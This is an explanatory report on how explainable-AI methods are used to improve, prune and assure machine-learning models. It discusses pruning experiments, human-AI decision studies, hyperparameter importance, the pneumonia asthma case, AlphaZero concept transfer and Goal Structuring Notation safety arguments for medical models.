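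One way to change the training data is to give some examples more weight. *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks* describes a method that sets these weights from SHAP values and then retrains the network, and reports an accuracy gain of about 4 per cent. Retraining can improve accuracy by itself, so a fair comparison would use the same amount of retraining on equally weighted examples. A stricter comparison would give more weight to the examples the network fits worst, which requires no explanations.

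Developers can also create new examples. *Explainable AI*, which deals with languages that have little labelled text, proposes altering the less important features of existing examples and keeping most of the important ones. But if the pedestrian classifier relies on painted panels, this procedure would keep the panels in the new pictures.

Developers can change the features by strengthening those with high attributions and weakening the rest. *Strategies to exploit XAI to improve classification systems* (2023) compares several explanation methods for this use, and integrated gradients gave useful results on image data. But an attribution explains the score of one class, and the right class of a new image is unknown. If developers explain the class that the network already scores highest, they may only make the network more confident in a mistake.

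The penalties for relying on shortcuts change the loss. *The Impact of an XAI-Augmented Approach on Binary Classification with Scarce Data* (2024) proposes a different change for small datasets. After each pass through the training data, the developers compute SHAP values, turn them into a prediction, and add a penalty to the usual loss when that prediction disagrees with the true label. This seems unlikely to help much, because with exact SHAP values the added penalty would only repeat the usual loss.

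Changing the gradients means controlling how much each part of the network learns from an example. To teach the pedestrian classifier about cyclists without making it forget pedestrians, for example, developers could slow down learning in the neurons that matter most for recognizing pedestrians. The obvious alternative is to mix some of the old pedestrian pictures into the new training data.

### Pruning a trained network

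The best-controlled experiments concern pruning, which removes parts of a trained network so that it needs less memory or runs faster. In a car travelling at 50 km/h, a classifier that produces its output a twentieth of a second sooner leaves an extra 70 centimetres in which to stop. Developers have to choose which parts to remove, and an explanation method can rank the parts by their contribution to the output.

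In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) ranked the filters of image networks, the units that respond to particular visual patterns. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that exposed the source tag in the horse pictures. They then removed the lowest-ranked filters, retrained the network, and compared the result with those from simpler rankings based on the size of the weights or gradients.

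| Network, dataset and share of filters removed | Unpruned | Ranked by weight | Ranked by gradient | Ranked by LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, scenes, 55% | 88.3% | 80.2% | 78.7% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-50, sports events, 55% | 96.2% | 88.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% |
| VGG-16, small photographs, 30% | 91.0% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 93.4% |

LRP clearly did best on the first two datasets. On the small photographs, the LRP version gained 2.4 percentage points over the unpruned network, but ranking by weight gave practically the same gain. The explanation therefore contributed almost nothing to the improvement, which a comparison with the unpruned network alone would not have shown.

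The comparison also depends on what the developers want to save. With the same share of filters removed, the LRP version of ResNet-50 needed about 3.0 billion operations per image on the scenes, and the gradient version needed 2.4 billion. A team that cared about speed would want to compare them at the same number of operations.

In *C-SWAP*, Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025) added the most basic control, removing units at random. They did no retraining. Their score summarises how accurate a network remains as they remove more of it, and higher is better.

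| How they chose the units | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 25.0 | 30.8 | 19.8 | 34.2 |
| Smallest weights | 26.0 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 40.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 65.5 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 44.0 |
| Causal test, ranked once | 49.5 | 42.3 | 28.7 | 38.5 |
| Causal test, repeated during pruning (C-SWAP) | 72.1 | 80.3 | 49.4 | 68.1 |

Bauvin and colleagues found that integrated gradients worked very well on ResNet-18 but did worse than chance on the larger ResNet-50. The other four attribution methods they tried on ResNet-50, including DeepLIFT and a form of LRP, also did worse than chance.

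Their own method, C-SWAP, tests each unit directly. It cuts the unit's outgoing connections, runs the network on 128 images per class, and measures how the probability of the right answer changes. If cutting the unit does no significant harm, C-SWAP removes it immediately and tests the next unit in the network that remains. Testing after each removal matters because two units may be able to replace each other, like the radar and camera in the car that brakes on either. If the developers ranked the units only once, before any pruning, they could remove both.

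Most of C-SWAP's advantage over integrated gradients came from repeating the test rather than from a better measure of importance. When Bauvin and colleagues used the causal measure to rank the units only once, it did worse than integrated gradients on two of the four networks. They did not repeat the test for integrated gradients.

A simple rule can do as well as an explanation method at choosing which weights to remove from a language model. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) removed half the weights in the pruned layers of three models without retraining. Llama-3-8B's average score on a set of tasks fell from 63.9 per cent to 38.8 per cent when they removed the smallest weights, to 55.2 per cent when they used LRP, the explanation method, and to 57.1 per cent when they used Wanda, which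 considers only the weights and how active their inputs are. LRP could outperform Wanda when they gave it more reference text. Hatefi and colleagues also note that current hardware is not well suited to networks with individual weights missing, so a model pruned this way may be smaller without being much faster.

An average score can also hide the loss of an ability that the system seldom needs. C-SWAP keeps any unit that significantly helps at least one class. When Bauvin and colleagues tested all classes together, the method removed too many units and lost critical information. But testing by class would not protect a unit that matters only for pedestrians in front of buses, since those pictures are a small part of one class. Developers should test a pruned classifier on the rare cases they know to be dangerous before using it.

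### The person and the model together

In many settings a person makes the final decision with a model's advice, so the accuracy that matters is that of the two together. An explanation could raise this accuracy without changing the model.

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations help people make better decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that in every earlier study they compared, the model did better alone than with a person. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with a model that explained its answers. The model alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time, so removing the person would have improved the decisions more than adding explanations did.

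Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, about 100 in each condition, to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted phrases chosen by LIME. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

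On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88 per cent. On all three tasks, adding explanations did not improve accuracy by more than the margin of error.

Although average accuracy did not change, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept its answer either way. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance. The book reviews were a partial exception. Explaining the model's answer raised accuracy on them by 5 per cent when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy for people to see.

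These were ordinary people doing simple tasks, and experts might use explanations better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested hospital clinicians in 13 American states in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

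According to Patient Safety Learning's (2023) summary of the results, a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not restore it. The 4.4-point gain is measured against clinicians who had neither the model's advice nor explanations, so most of it may have come from the advice.

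A more recent review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study that separates the effect of the AI's prediction from the effect of the explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the map. The second gain amounts to about 7 more correct readings out of 875 and was not statistically significant. Because the maps came last, it may have come from looking at the scans again. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

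### Can people use explanations to catch errors?

People often defend explanations as a safety measure with an argument like this:

1. Users look at the explanation.
2. When the output is wrong, the explanation reveals it.
3. Users then reject the output and reach the right answer.
4. They do not reject so many correct outputs that the benefit disappears.
5. Explanations therefore make decisions safer.

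Users don't always use the explanations they are shown, and some use them for purposes other than checking the model's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the model's information and analysed a sample of the answers. Among those who had seen explanations, 42 per cent mentioned using them, 9 per cent said they had used them to skim the text faster, and only 5 per cent said they had used them to check the model's reasoning. These are participants' own accounts, so they may be incomplete.

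*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a more direct check of whether clinicians use explanations. In 10 cases, without telling the clinicians, the researchers paired the recommended insulin dose with a false explanation, made by shuffling the features and their contributions. If clinicians decide equally well with true and shuffled explanations, they are probably not using the content of the explanations.

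Even a careful user may find no sign of the model's error in an explanation. Suppose a review praises a book for three sentences and then calls the ending a waste of time. If the model wrongly labels the review positive, the explanation highlights the praise. The highlighting is faithful to the model, but it makes the wrong label seem justified. Bansal and colleagues found that replacing LIME's phrases with ones a person had chosen did not make people more accurate, although more of them called the explanations useful.

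Experts have used explanations to find serious faults in other circumstances. Bansal and colleagues mention that medical experts noticed the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma by reading a global explanation, when no patient was waiting for a decision. This supports explaining models to the people who check them, but it is much weaker evidence that a doctor will notice the same fault while treating one patient.

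A user who suspects an error still has to know the right answer. Bansal and colleagues showed people reasons for both possible answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not rise significantly. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues measured final diagnoses, so we can't tell whether the clinicians failed to see that the biased model was wrong or saw it and followed the advice anyway.

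There is some contrary evidence. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When both their first judgement and the AI's prediction were wrong, seeing the explanation of that prediction moved their judgements towards the right answer. An explanation can therefore make people think again, at least when they are not experts and have time to reflect.

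Rejecting correct outputs can easily cancel the benefit. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and explanations lead users to reject an extra share $g$ of its wrong outputs and an extra share $h$ of its correct ones. If users always find the right answer after rejecting a wrong output, accuracy rises only when

$$(1-p)\,g>p\,h$$

If a model is right 84 per cent of the time, like the one that judged the reviews, the share of its errors that users catch has to rise by more than 5.25 percentage points for every percentage point of its correct outputs they reject, and if it is right 99 per cent of the time, by more than 99 points. A safety team may accept a lower ratio, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If accepting a wrong output does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, about 5 points are enough for the 99 per cent model.

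Any experiment on this question has to include wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but its participants saw only correct advice, so someone who agreed with everything would have scored perfectly. Such a study can show that explanations make people less likely to reject good advice, but not that they help people catch errors.

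A hospital that wants to rely on its doctors to catch a model's mistakes should therefore test them on real mistakes, and compare how well they do with explanations and with a plain confidence score. It could also ask doctors for their own diagnosis before showing them the model's, or have the model generate arguments against its own recommendation, as Bansal and colleagues suggest. Doctors who have already committed to a diagnosis are less likely to adopt the model's by default, but making the whole diagnosis themselves would take up much of the time the hospital had hoped to save.

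## Discovering which parameters and features are influential

Discovery, the last of the University of York's four purposes, means finding the "parameters or characteristics" that significantly affect what a system learns.

### Four meanings of "influential"

York's phrase could refer to four different things, and each needs its own method.

| What may be influential | Example question about the pedestrian classifier | Method |
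|---|---|---|
| Input features | How much does the background behind a person affect the score? | Feature attributions over many images |
| Training examples | Which pictures taught it to ignore people in front of buses? | Influence functions, or retraining without those pictures |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | Would larger images have produced a better classifier? | Functional analysis of variance |
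| Internal weights or learnt concepts | Does the network represent "printed picture" internally, and does it use that? | Find the matching pattern of activity, change it and watch the output |

York's wording fits training examples and settings best, because both determine what the classifier learns. An input feature affects the output of a trained classifier. To find out how much the feature affected the learning, developers have to retrain without it, and that effect may differ from its effect on the output. For example, a classifier that relies on pavements might do badly if someone erased them from its test images, but a new one trained without pavements might learn to use kerbs and do just as well.

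"Parameter" is ambiguous too, since engineers use it for a network's weights and sometimes for its training settings. Anyone who calls a parameter influential in a safety report should say which meaning they intend.

### Which training settings matter

Developers choose hyperparameters before training. Examples are the size of the images and the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Suppose they train four pedestrian classifiers and get these detection rates:

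| | Small images | Large images |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 80% | 84% |
| High learning rate | 70% | 86% |

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014) point out in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* that changing one setting at a time shows its effect for only one choice of all the others. For example, a developer working with large images might find that raising the learning rate gains 2 points, when the same change would lose 10 with small images.

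Functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA) averages over the other settings instead. The four results average 80 per cent. The low learning rate averages 82 and the high one 78, each 2 points from the overall average, which gives a variance of 2² = 4. Small images average 75 and large ones 85, for a variance of 25. The total variance of the four results is 38, so 9 remains, and it comes from the interaction between the two settings. The importance of any setting or combination $U$ is its share of the total:

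$$F_U=\frac{V_U}{V}$$

Image size accounts for about two thirds of the variation here, the learning rate for about a tenth, and their interaction for almost a quarter.

With dozens of settings, nobody can train the system with every combination. Hutter and colleagues therefore fit a random forest to the runs that developers have already done while tuning the system. The forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are averaged, predicts performance from the settings, and they calculate the shares from its predictions. They found that a few settings accounted for most of the variation, even when there were very many.

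These shares depend on the range of values the developers consider. If they try only nearly identical learning rates, the learning rate will look unimportant. The shares also depend on the data. *Hyperparameter Importance for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree's maximum depth, which is important when features interact but hardly matters when their effects simply add up. However, van Rijn and Hutter (2018) applied functional ANOVA to three types of model on 100 datasets and found that trends in which settings mattered, and which values worked well, generalised to new datasets.

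Developers can also choose which performance measure to analyse. A safety team might use the miss rate for people in front of buses instead of overall accuracy, and could well find that different settings matter.

### From single explanations to a general finding

To find out which input features are influential in general, developers can explain many decisions and combine the results. The usual summary is the mean absolute attribution. If $\phi_j^{(i)}$ is the attribution of feature $j$ in case $i$, its importance over $N$ cases is

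$$I_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

Taking absolute values before averaging prevents contributions in opposite directions from cancelling. If the brightness of the image contributes +0.4 to the score for "pedestrian" in 50 of 100 images and −0.4 in the other 50, its signed average is zero, as if brightness made no difference, but its mean absolute value is 0.4. In a linear model with SHAP values measured from the average of the same images, the signed average is zero for every feature.

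The mean absolute value can still hide a feature that is rare but dangerous. If a painted panel contributes −0.8 in one image and nothing in the other 99, its mean absolute value is 0.008, a fiftieth of the figure for brightness. *Designing Explainable Predictive Machine Learning Artifacts* (2023) describes plots that keep more detail. A beeswarm plot has a dot for every case, so the panel would appear as a single dot far from the rest.

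A dependence plot, which plots a feature's value against its attribution, would show why brightness has both positive and negative contributions. If brightness contributes −0.4 in dark images and +0.4 in bright ones, the developers should collect more night pictures. If equally bright images have contributions of both +0.4 and −0.4, brightness is interacting with something else, such as whether the person's clothes are pale or dark, and more night pictures alone might not help.

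Developers can also group cases with similar explanations, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse pictures. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) uses such groups to show the different ways a model reaches similar predictions. For example, two people may get a low pedestrian score, one because of a dark coat and the other because of a bus. When *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) grouped people in a mortality study by their explanations, it found subgroups with distinct risk factors. Grouping by the original features would have required deciding how many years of age equal a given difference in blood pressure. Attributions avoid this problem because they are all in the units of the model's output.

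A general finding covers only the kinds of cases that went into it. Averaging also can't remove an error that the explanation method makes every time. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives no credit to black coats.

### Features that carry the same information

When features are correlated, their influence can be split between them or hidden. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) warn in their review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between closely related measurements, such as systolic and mean blood pressure.

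Suppose a car has two sensors that always agree, and three models each compute a score as a weighted sum of the two readings, with different weights in each model. In every model, the score is 0.4 higher when both sensors read 1 than at the baseline, where both read 0.

| Model | Attribution to sensor A | Attribution to sensor B | Change in score if A fails and reads 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the weight | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
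| Ignores B | +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Sets them against each other | +1.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

In the first model, a third feature worth 0.3 would rank above both sensors, even though the two sensors together matter more. In the second, B looks useless although it carries the same information as A. In the third, both look very influential, but most of their influence cancels out.

These attributions describe the three models correctly, and an engineer worried about a sensor failure needs to know how they differ. The attributions mislead only someone who wants to know which sensor carries useful information. A version of SHAP that fills in missing features consistently with the known ones would instead mislead the engineer. Because either reading reveals the other, it would give each sensor 0.2 in all three models, including the one that ignores B.

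Developers can measure the joint influence of related features by adding their attributions within each case before taking the absolute value. The result is 0.4 for all three models. Taking absolute values first would give 1.6 for the third model.

### Influence on the model and cause in the world

A feature can strongly influence a model's predictions even if it doesn't cause the outcome or has the opposite effect on it. The standard example comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015), which describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a different program, which learned readable rules from the data, had produced the rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk.

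The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have removed the care that was keeping them alive.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They knew ways to correct this, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, a less accurate model. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could fix this by changing one weight.

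Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5. The asthma effect was easy to see in the graph of the asthma term, and an expert could remove the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

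Removing the asthma feature from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because the records also included wheezing, and a new model might use that to identify many of the same patients.

The graphs revealed other suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because patients with these histories received earlier or more aggressive care. Caruana and colleagues proposed investigating these patterns before removing either term. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the rule-learning program of the 1990s had found no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the researchers believe the neural networks had learned those patterns. A discovery method that reveals one problem can therefore miss others of the same kind.

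Some patterns came from how the hospitals kept records. Patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors tended not to order the test for people who seemed healthy. If a hospital started testing everyone, the model could no longer use missing results to predict risk.

Whether such patterns need repair depends on the model's use. In a talk, Caruana (2022) said the original pneumonia model was correct for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, whereas a doctor wants to know what will happen if that care changes. The doctor can't learn this from explanations of the model. A randomised trial could show it, but Caruana and colleagues note that varying patients' care in this way is usually unethical,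 so developers often have to rely on experts who know how hospitals treat patients.

### Checking discoveries against anaesthetists

Researchers at the University of Washington looked for influential features in Prescience, a system that predicts low blood oxygen during surgery. They trained and evaluated it on records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. Five anaesthetists then estimated the risk in recorded cases, some with the system's predictions and explanations and some without. The table gives AUCs.

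| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | With Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, for the whole operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery, for the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthetists improved considerably, but we can't tell whether the explanations helped, because they always came with a prediction. Wang and colleagues report that no prospective trial in anaesthesia has yet shown that adding explanations improves patients' outcomes.

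Four anaesthetists listed the most important risk factors before using the system, and their ranking broadly agreed with the system's average feature importances. This agreement makes it less likely that the model relied mainly on something absurd, but it can't confirm anything the anaesthetists did not already believe.

The anaesthetists ranked lung disease second and asthma fourth among the risk factors at the start of an operation, but neither was important to the model, because the hospital data recorded them poorly. A low ranking may therefore reflect poor records more than low risk to patients. The hospital where the operation took place was a strong predictor at the start, probably because one of the two hospitals was a major trauma centre. It became insignificant during surgery, presumably because the live measurements already captured the difference between the two hospitals' patients.

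The model also quantified known risks. Predicted risk rose steadily once a patient's body mass index passed 26, and had more than doubled above 50. Risk was also higher when the gas supplied to the patient contained less than 40 per cent oxygen, which led the researchers to suggest that the common practice of supplying about 30 per cent might be harmful. But risk increased at high oxygen levels too. Extra oxygen is unlikely to lower a patient's blood oxygen, so anaesthetists were probably giving more of it to patients who were already in danger. The researchers acknowledge that differences between patients could explain this result. Such differences could also affect their finding about low oxygen levels, so a hospital would need a trial before changing its practice.

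### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program learned

Chess allows a stricter check, because researchers can teach people a discovery and see whether they play differently. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts corresponded to patterns inside its network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not have. Their method had four steps:

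1. Find positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. Compare the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and find a simple direction in the network's internal activity that separates them. This direction represents a candidate concept.
3. Train an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, and discard the concept if this version does not get better at new examples.
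4. Keep the concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games represent it better than patterns from human games.

The third step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. Each grandmaster saw different concepts, without names or descriptions.

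| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which is reasonable because AlphaZero is far stronger than any person. But no grandmaster studied ordinary AlphaZero positions for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. They did run such a comparison on the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions. The evidence that the concepts can be taught is therefore stronger for the program than for the grandmasters.

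### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

Pleiades, a 2025 model from the company Prima Mente, analyses fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, examined how Pleiades detected Alzheimer's disease and concluded that patterns in the fragments, including their lengths, were important. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that these patterns reflect biological processes such as how cells die.

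Goodfire then trained a much simpler model on fragment length alone, and it distinguished people with and without the disease with an AUC of 0.78. This is a better check than another explanation of Pleiades would have been, because it shows that fragment length is informative by itself. It does not show why fragment length is informative, and any difference in how clinics stored or processed the two groups' blood might also have changed the fragments. The study was a pilot, and a test on blood from new clinics that handled both groups' samples identically would help rule this out.

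### Turning a discovery into assurance evidence

A ranking of influential features becomes assurance evidence only when the team uses it to check or change something, for example by designing a new test. After repairing the pneumonia model, the developers could take every patient's record, add or remove asthma, and confirm that adding it never lowers the predicted risk. They should run the same test on wheezing and chest pain.

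A discovery may also show that a requirement was wrong. "Predict the risk of death" is a poor requirement for deciding whom to send home, because it doesn't specify the care that patients will receive. The hospital could change it to "predict the risk of death if treated at home", or require a doctor to review every pneumonia patient with asthma, whatever the score. If a hyperparameter such as image size accounts for most of the variation in pedestrian detection, the developers could require a minimum image size in every future version of the classifier.

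Other discoveries show what to monitor once the system is in use. The hospital could track how many patients have no urea result, since the model depends on doctors' habits in ordering that test. *Explainable AI for Trees* tracked how much each feature contributed to the error of a hospital model over time. The contribution of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, rose steadily, which showed that the feature's meaning or effect had drifted. This monitoring is useful as evidence only if the team decides in advance how large a change requires action and who will act.

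## How explanations enter an assurance case

A hospital that discovers its model relies on missing blood tests still has to work out which safety claim this affects. Engineers often do so with Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which represents an assurance case as a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. It has four main elements:

- A *goal* is a claim, such as "the classifier detects people who step out in front of buses".
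- A *strategy* is the author's way of dividing a goal into smaller ones, for instance by arguing separately about daylight and darkness.
- *Context* limits what a claim covers, such as city streets at up to 50 km/h.
- A *solution* refers to evidence, such as test results on 300 new pictures.

Reviewers can quickly see which claims have no evidence, and a diamond marks any claim that the author still has to develop. But a line from a solution to a goal records only that the author thinks the evidence supports the claim, so the reviewer has to check whether it does.

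### A pattern for arguing that a model is interpretable

Safety engineers reuse good arguments as patterns, which are argument trees with blanks to fill in. Ward and Habli wrote one for the claim that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Their pattern requires the right method, context and format.

The method has to give the kind of explanation people need, and the explanation has to be faithful enough. It also has to suit the context, which covers time, setting and audience. A doctor may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while a car may need to supply one only after an incident. An explanation that only engineers in their office can produce is no use to a doctor on the ward. The audience also has to be able to understand the format.

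Ward and Habli apply the pattern to DeepMind's two-network system for eye disease, which maps the tissues in a retinal scan before making a diagnosis.

| Part of the pattern | How they fill it in |
|---|---|
| Method | The system's structure, including the map, lets clinicians follow its logic |
| Time | The map appears alongside each diagnosis |
| Setting | Clinicians can see it where they diagnose retinal disease |
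| Audience | Retinal clinicians |
| Format | A tissue map followed by a diagnosis, much as clinicians normally work |

They consider the method faithful by definition, because the explanation is the system's own structure. They are right that the diagnosis came from the map, but the second network might respond to details in it that no clinician would notice, such as a slightly ragged edge between two tissues.

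The argument about format is weaker. Clinicians will probably understand the map because the system works in much the same order as they do, but they may not notice when the map or the diagnosis is wrong. The hospital could find out by counting how many wrong diagnoses clinicians catch.

Whether it needs to do this depends on why the system must be "sufficiently interpretable", which is the first question Ward and Habli tell users to ask. If the hospital is relying on clinicians to catch mistakes, its safety case needs that count. If it only wants to be able to investigate incidents, storing the map with each diagnosis may be enough. The pattern supplies one part of a larger argument, since an interpretable system can still be unsafe.

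Ward and Habli also recommend issuing several versions of the argument as the system develops. Explanations can reveal weaknesses first in the data and later in the model, and once the system is in use, they help people understand individual decisions.

### A safety argument for a ventilator model

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) used explanations as evidence for safety itself. The paper's neural network predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready for extubation, the removal of the breathing tube, within the next hour. Staff who remove the tube too early may urgently have to put it back, while waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of complications such as pneumonia.

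The top goal in their argument is that the model meets the requirement that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". Their strategy is to argue over the stages of development. They left the claims about data quality and correct software undeveloped, and supported the others as follows:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The choice of algorithm took account of both performance and explainability | Comparison of six types of model |
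| The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement | Influential training examples for one wrong prediction |
| The model has learned a valid clinical association | DeepLIFT ranking of the features, checked against clinical knowledge |
| The model is robust | Three counterfactuals for one patient |

A convolutional neural network performed much better than the other models, with an AUC of 0.923 compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. For a random pair of patients, one ready and one not, the network will rank them in the wrong order about 8 times in 100 and logistic regression about 17 times. That is a good reason to give up a readable model, provided the team has tried the best readable ones.

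Jia and colleagues show that the network outperformed the readable models they tried, but their evidence does not support their broader claim that it outperforms intrinsically explainable methods. They include generalised additive models among those methods but did not test one. That omission matters because such a model did slightly better than both logistic regression and random forests at predicting deaths from pneumonia.

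The AUC figures are also used to support the claim that the model performs well. But being the best of six models does not make it good enough, and AUC does not measure how many hours too early or too late the wrong predictions were. This is a serious gap because the top goal is about timing.

### One wrong prediction and its training examples

Jia and colleagues were unsure whether to train the network on patients whose extubation failed, meaning they needed the tube again within 48 hours. Some of these patients may have come off the ventilator too early, and the network could learn to repeat the mistake. They trained one network with these patients and one without, and the two differed only slightly in accuracy.

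They then randomly picked a test case on which the networks disagreed. The first network correctly predicted that ventilation should continue. The second, trained with the failed extubations, predicted that the patient was ready for extubation. Influence functions ranked the training examples by their effect on this case, and 3 of the 15 most harmful came from failed extubations. Of the most influential examples from failed extubations, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore excluded the patients with failed extubations and kept the first network.

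The 3 in 15 figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not report what share of all training patients had failed extubations. If a fifth of the training examples came from such patients, 3 in 15 is what we would expect by chance. If only one in fifty did, we would see three or more by chance about 0.3 per cent of the time, assuming the examples are independent.

Comparing harmful with helpful examples avoids this problem, but the result can depend on which case is chosen. One network had trained on failed extubations and the other had not, and the chosen case was one that only the first network got wrong. Patients with failed extubations were therefore likely to look harmful. In a case that only the first network got right, the same analysis might have made them look helpful.

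Error counts would be better evidence. Jia and colleagues had both networks, so they could have reported how many patients each one wrongly classified as ready to come off the ventilator and how many it wrongly classified as not ready.

Excluding these patients also means the network will be used on a kind of patient it was never trained on, because nobody will know beforehand whose extubation will fail. Keeping them and relabelling them as not ready would have been wrong for those whose extubation failed for some other reason, and Jia and colleagues describe the causes of failure as complex and unclear.

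### A ranking that clinicians recognise

Jia and colleagues averaged the network's DeepLIFT attributions over the whole dataset to show that it had learned a valid clinical association. The most important feature was how sedated the patient was, followed by the proportion of oxygen in the supplied gas, the ventilator's mode, and two airway pressures, one of which was PEEP. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero.

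The ranking agreed with the views of the clinicians consulted and with published evidence. For example, the first item on a checklist for taking patients off ventilators is whether the patient is cooperative and free of pain, and the third covers oxygen and positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP).

This agreement may partly reflect plausibility, because clinicians can judge whether a ranking makes medical sense but not whether it is faithful to the network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attribution and several other methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard statistical methods found apparent brain responses to the emotions in the pictures because the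 researchers had deliberately not corrected for the many comparisons.

Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternatives. Jia and colleagues could have mixed their ranking with several rankings from networks that had learned nothing useful, and asked clinicians to rate them all without telling them which was which. If the clinicians had also approved of the other rankings, their approval of the real one would have meant little.

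A more realistic reference might also have produced a different ranking. DeepLIFT compared each patient with an imaginary one who had the lowest recorded value of every feature, including age, heart rate and blood pressure. The average can mislead too if it kept the signs of the attributions, because opposite effects of gender would have cancelled out.

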